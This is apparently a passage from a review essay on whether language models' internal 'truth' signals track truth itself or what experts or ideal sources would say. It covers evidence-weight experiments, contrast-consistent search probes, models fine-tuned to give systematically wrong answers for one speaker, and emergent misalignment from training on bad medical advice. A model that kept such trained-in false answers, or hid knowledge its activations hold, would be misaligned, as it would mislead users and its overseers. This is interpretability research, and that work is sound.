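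In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that estimate is worth. They gave assistants the same evidence in two forms, a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence stating how many were heads and how many were tails. A Bayesian would hold the same belief after either, with a weight of 64.

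To measure weight, they added new tosses and checked how far the estimate depended on the old evidence and how far on the new. If a share π of n old tosses were heads, and a share κ of m new ones, the Bayesian estimate is

(1 + nπ + mκ) / (n + m + 2)

so π has n/m times as much influence as κ. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, it should have four times as much. If it has only twice as much in some model, the model is treating 64 tosses as if they were 32.

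The most direct test used cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate, within 0.02, from the list and from the summary. The researchers then added the same 16 tosses to both. Of the six models they ran on their own computers, four changed their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much with the summary as with the list. A fifth changed its estimates 2.5 times as much with the list as with the summary, and the sixth changed its estimates about equally with both.

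Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 coin tosses the weight of 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the question. A Bayesian would use the same belief to predict the next toss and the next hundred, but the largest model gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 9 observations when asked how many of the next hundred would be heads, and 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

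Li and colleagues suggest that the models make a fresh estimate from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. Results with written reasoning support this explanation. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 whether they were listed or summarized, and if a model miscounted, its answer followed the mistaken count. Among proprietary models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

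The researchers also compared a model's estimate with its prediction of the next item in the list, which is closer to ordinary text prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two responded to different evidence. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose by 10 percentage points, the model's probability that the next item would be heads rose by 7.4 points, but its stated estimate of the coin's behaviour rose by only 0.2 points. When the prompt stated the coin's rate instead, the estimate followed it and the prediction hardly changed. This model therefore had no single number that could be called its credence about the coin. The two measures were closer together in the larger models.

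These results suggest that comparing a model's estimates before and after it sees new evidence would test the deflationary argument better than comparing two numbers once. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of three claims: that the elliptic-curve seeds came from English sentences, that an ideal source would endorse this story, and that a specialist endorsed it before October 2026. A researcher could then add to each prompt the program run that reproduced the seeds. If the model is coherent, the first two probabilities should fall almost to 0, while the third should stay near 0.8. If the second also stayed near 0.8, the model was probably predicting the specialists all along, even though its first three answers matched.

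The researcher would need to control for wording. Li and colleagues' two questions about the coin had the same correct answer, but the same new tosses affected the answers to them differently. A difference between answers about truth and answers about an ideal source would therefore mean little unless it was larger than the difference between answers to two wordings of the question about truth.

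## Internal measurements of truth and of attributed belief

If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 both to a claim and to an ideal expert endorsing it, it may have computed one estimate and used it twice, or computed two estimates that happen to agree. Its answers alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to examine its activations. They have found signals there that track truth fairly well, but it is hard to show that such a signal represents truth rather than what some well-informed person believes.

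### Equal values and different variables

A car's speedometer measures how fast the wheels turn, and on a dry road it shows the same speed as a satellite receiver. Driving more miles on dry roads will never reveal that the two instruments measure different things. But if the wheels spin on ice, the speedometer may show 50 while the receiver shows 0.

A model's activations could contain two variables that agree in the same way, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether experts accept it. A probe trained on questions that experts answer correctly may read either, so researchers have to change something that affects one variable and not the other. In a coherent model, two changes to the prompt should have these effects:

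| Change to the prompt | Estimate of truth | Belief of the speaker in the prompt | Prediction of the best actual source | Prediction of an ideal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different speaker, but no new evidence | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Evidence that no writer had | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |

Changing the speaker can distinguish a model's estimate of truth from its estimate of the speaker's belief, and adding new evidence can distinguish it from the model's estimate of the best actual source's opinion. Neither change can distinguish it from the model's estimate of an ideal source's opinion, because a coherent model must change both estimates by the same amount, unless the statement is about sources.

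Researchers can also alter the activations directly. Suppose a model has a single estimate of 0.8 and copies it whenever someone asks about an ideal source. Lowering the original to 0.1 will lower both the model's own answer and its answer about the source, while lowering the copy will lower only the answer about the source. If the model instead has two independent estimates of 0.8, lowering one will leave the other unchanged. The proof that the two probabilities are equal allows either arrangement, because it concerns only their values. But two independent estimates could more easily diverge on an unfamiliar question.

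Most of the evidence comes from linear probes. A layer's activations are a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

Two probes can have a cosine similarity of zero and still give the same score to every statement in a dataset. For example, in a hypothetical layer with only two numbers, the first for truth and the second for expert opinion, a probe that uses only the first is perpendicular to a probe that uses only the second. If experts are right about every statement in the dataset, the two probes' scores will be identical. Perpendicular directions therefore don't show that two properties differ in value on any statement.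 To show a difference, researchers need statements on which the scores disagree.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe rather than what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by training a probe without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

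For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers gave a model one text that answered "Yes" and another that answered "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activations from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activations from the "No" texts, so that the probe would not simply detect the last word. The probe then gave the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training reduced

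(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises the probe for staying at 50/50. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment for models that favoured one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8% using that model's activations. The misleading examples generally had little effect on the other models.

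Burns and colleagues argued that few properties other than truth would be so consistent. Burns's proposal for distinguishing a model's beliefs from human ones also relied on this assumption. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could track whether a question contains the letter z. If it does, the probe assigns a probability of 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and otherwise it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0.

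The theorem shows that a low loss is no reason to think that the probe has found truth. It does not show that training would find a low-loss probe that tracks something else, or that such a probe could be linear. For the deflationary argument, the alternative to truth that matters is expert opinion, which passes the test as easily as truth does because an expert who accepts a statement rejects its negation. The opinions of any other consistent speaker, however mistaken, would pass for the same reason.

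Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice, mostly using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, the probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

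In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen verdict as hers. The probes predicted her verdict instead of the review's actual tone. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic, and the prompt didn't include her answer for the text in question. Earlier examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half predicted her wrong answers about companies, while the rest mostly gave the right ones.

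It is less certain that the probes had found a representation of Alice's belief. The researchers point out that a probe in the film experiment could have got the same results by checking whether the word in her verdict matched the word in the answer. Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers, but CCS had no way to pick them out.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested CCS on questions about popular misconceptions. With Chinchilla, the prompt about Professor Smith made CCS more accurate, but so did a version that kept his instructions and did not mention him. The improvement therefore did not depend on having an expert in the prompt.

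CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failures to the implicit assumption that the next most prominent difference is truth. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised* warns that a method may instead find a feature that people can't detect and so wouldn't know to remove.

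### Models trained to err for one speaker

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe follows truth when a model's answers do not. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight open models across 12 tasks to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, so he calls 37 + 15 = 62 true.

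The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the right answer is also the model's answer, and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. They then rescaled each result so that 0% corresponds to a probe trained on Bob's answers and 100% to a probe trained and tested on correct answers with Alice.

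The best kind of probe reached 89% on this scale. It still reached 75% when the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. That corresponds to a ranking score of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's level and 0.87 for Alice's. CCS reached 54% in the same test, and only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions without regard to difficulty or speaker. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's.

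This is good evidence that a middle-layer probe detects something other than the model's next answer or the current speaker's belief. However, the probe could be detecting what Alice would say, because she was right in every example and her beliefs always matched the truth. Mallen and colleagues considered the possibility that a model represents each character's knowledge in all contexts, including those where the character is absent. If so, a probe on a prompt about Bob might detect Alice's opinion.

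Another of their results makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not switch to the model's correct answers either when applied to prompts with Alice. Bob's false rule therefore seems to have left a signal that persisted when he was absent. If a false rule's signal can persist across speakers, persistence doesn't show that a signal represents truth.

Alice never makes a mistake on these tasks, so she represents both the best actual source and an ideal source. The experiment separates truth only from the beliefs of an unreliable speaker. The researchers doubt that every character has a permanent representation, and call it implausible that a base model would represent Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts. A general representation of what informed people think seems much more likely, since it would help a model predict a great deal of text.

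Mallen and colleagues also moved each activation to its mirror image along the probe's direction, so that one the probe had classified as true was now classified as false, and checked the model's answers on Bob's prompts. Some directions affected the answers much more than others, but the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes tracked truth best. Testing the rival reading would also have required asking the altered model what Alice thought. If her predicted opinion changed whenever the model's own verdict did, one representation might serve for both.

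### What people used to believe

Historical errors are a more natural way to separate truth from belief, because past writers sincerely believed many claims that a modern model has good evidence against. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as the view of Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

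They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts. They trained a second probe to distinguish historical falsehoods that people of the era accepted from ones they rejected, which it did with 95.2% accuracy. The directions of the two probes were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. That figure alone proves little, but the truth probe also scored the falsehoods people accepted no higher than the ones they rejected, although the activations clearly contained information about who would have accepted them. Its average scores were −1.10 for accepted falsehoods, −0.97 for rejected falsehoods and 0.41 for true statements that people of the era accepted.

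The researchers also prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be one of these characters, and it identified as that character every time. The prompt lowered the truth scores of all kinds of statement, but lowered those of the character's own false beliefs least. To compare the effects of further training, the researchers used a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, raised them by 0.12.

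The models' behaviour partly matched these measurements. After a model had asserted one of the character's false beliefs, the researchers replied that many experts disagreed. The models with ordinary fine-tuning stood by the claim 14% of the time, and those with Open Character Training 62% of the time. The link was weaker for individual statements. A fine-tuned model defended claims with low truth scores about 7% of the time and claims with high scores about 27% of the time.

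Fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a larger effect. Such training can make a model harmful on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In Llama, this fine-tuning moved false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities up by 0.28 on the same scale. It also changed the truth direction, so a probe retrained on the new model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore mean something different in the next.

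This study separates truth from what writers of a past era typically believed, and even from what the best-informed of them believed, since Darwin was among the best sources on nature in 1882. But it does not separate truth from what the best source in the model's own training text would say, because the researchers counted a statement as false if modern consensus rejects it, and a well-informed modern writer rejects the aether too. A model trained only on text from before 1882 would presumably give the aether a high truth score.

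Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may track how coherent or how likely a statement is. They also cite Wentao Zhu and others, who found that linear probes can read a language model's representations of its own beliefs and of other people's. This makes the question about experts more pressing, because a probe could find the model's representation of someone else's belief instead of its own belief.

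### Where truth directions stop working

The studies so far assume that a model has a truth direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested how widely such a direction applies. They trained a probe at every layer of several models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using statements about which country a city is in, lists of cities to count, and sums. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

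A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on other statements of that form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 were wrong almost every time. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would fail in this way. The toy network that learned which attributes go with which subjects shows how training can produce such a signal. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation correctly, so by those layers the model seems to have computed something closer to truth.

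The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the simple geographical statements, the direction that best separated true from false became nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. If someone asks a model about truth and about an ideal source's opinion, the two resulting directions could therefore differ just because the prompts were worded differently, as with the two questions about the coin.

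One result does suggest a general signal. Probes trained on single sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, separated true geographical statements from false ones with an average ranking score of 0.96 at one late layer, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Such a probe can't be relying on a memory of geography. It may be detecting whether a statement is correct, but it could equally be detecting whether a competent writer would make the statement, since competent writers get both arithmetic and geography right.

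The probes did worst on questions that required several steps. A probe trained to check statements about two cities scored 0.57, close to chance, on statements that required counting among five, although a probe trained on the harder task scored 0.82. Probes trained on single sums also did much worse on sums with two or three operations. This is a serious limitation here because a model is most likely to represent a fact that no writer has stated when it has combined facts or done a calculation, and truth probes are least reliable in those cases.

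Poulis and colleagues did not vary the speaker or include any question on which informed people are wrong, so their tests do not distinguish truth from the beliefs of a typical writer, the best actual source or an ideal source. The tests do show that a probe may fail to track truth even when no speaker's opinion conflicts with it.

### True, false and neither

A low score from an ordinary truth probe may mean either that the model represents the statement as false or that it has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes with a third category, "neither". They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third category, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so that no model could have learned anything about them.

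Ordinary probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. The new method trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined their results. Each probe used every token in a statement instead of only the last one. The method was more accurate than the ordinary probes, including on subjects absent from its training data. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so a model can lack a signal for truth without having one for falsehood.

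A coherent credence can't behave like that, because a low probability for a statement means a high probability for its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe truth and falsehood as two kinds of support, both of which may be weak. The two descriptions are compatible if the probes measure both a credence and how much evidence it rests on. For example, a credence of 0.5 about Staakess rests on no evidence.

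A model that knows nothing about a statement can't predict what an ideal source would say about it, even though that source is never ignorant. The third category therefore may not distinguish the model's own view from its prediction of an ideal source, because the same signal could represent both. Predicting the best actual source is different, because the model can be confident that no geographer has ever written about Staakess.

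The experiment included no questions about any of these sources. Its labels also came from reference works, so it has the same drawback as marking answers against a key. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise this practice themselves, noting that a probe trained on human labels may reflect human knowledge instead of the model's. Their third category reduces the problem for statements the model knows nothing about, but not for those on which the model and its sources disagree. The "neither" probe may also partly detect strange words, because the invented names are unfamiliar strings of letters. The researchers recommend tests with more natural examples.

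They went further than most in checking whether their directions affect what a model says. They gave a model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted its activations along the direction for "true". They then compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The two effects differed by 0.44 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for a simple truth probe. The direction therefore plays some part in producing correct answers, but a direction for what reference books say would also favour "Latvia", so this test can't distinguish the two.

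### A test on experts' mistakes

To distinguish truth from the opinion of the best actual source, researchers need statements that the source gets wrong and for which the model has evidence of the mistake. None of these studies used such statements, but the imagined experiment with boiling points would supply them for 25 compounds. For a fair test, researchers would first have to confirm that the model could work out the right values for those compounds. They could then train a truth probe on compounds that the source reports correctly and apply it to the 25. If the probe favoured the source's values, it would be reading the source's opinion, whereas if it favoured the right values, it would be reading something that responds to evidence the source ignored.

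Researchers could also apply a truth probe to an existing model in the test that adds the program run for the elliptic-curve seeds to the prompt. Poulis and colleagues cite Stefan Schouten and others, who found that adding a premise to a prompt can change a truth probe's score for the statement that follows. But a probe might respond to a premise only because the prompt asserts it, so the researchers would need a control prompt that describes a program run that failed to reproduce the seeds. The score for the story about English sentences should fall when the prompt describes a successful run, but not when it describes a failed one.

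Even a probe that passed both tests might be reading the model's prediction of an ideal source. To check, researchers would have to shift the activations along the probe's direction and ask the model separately for the boiling point, for an ideal source's answer and for the best actual source's report. If the first two answers changed together while the third stayed the same, the model would probably be using one estimate for both, as a deflationist might hope. If only the first answer changed, the model would have a separate way of predicting an ideal source, and the two answers could still differ on other questions even if they agreed on this one before the shift.
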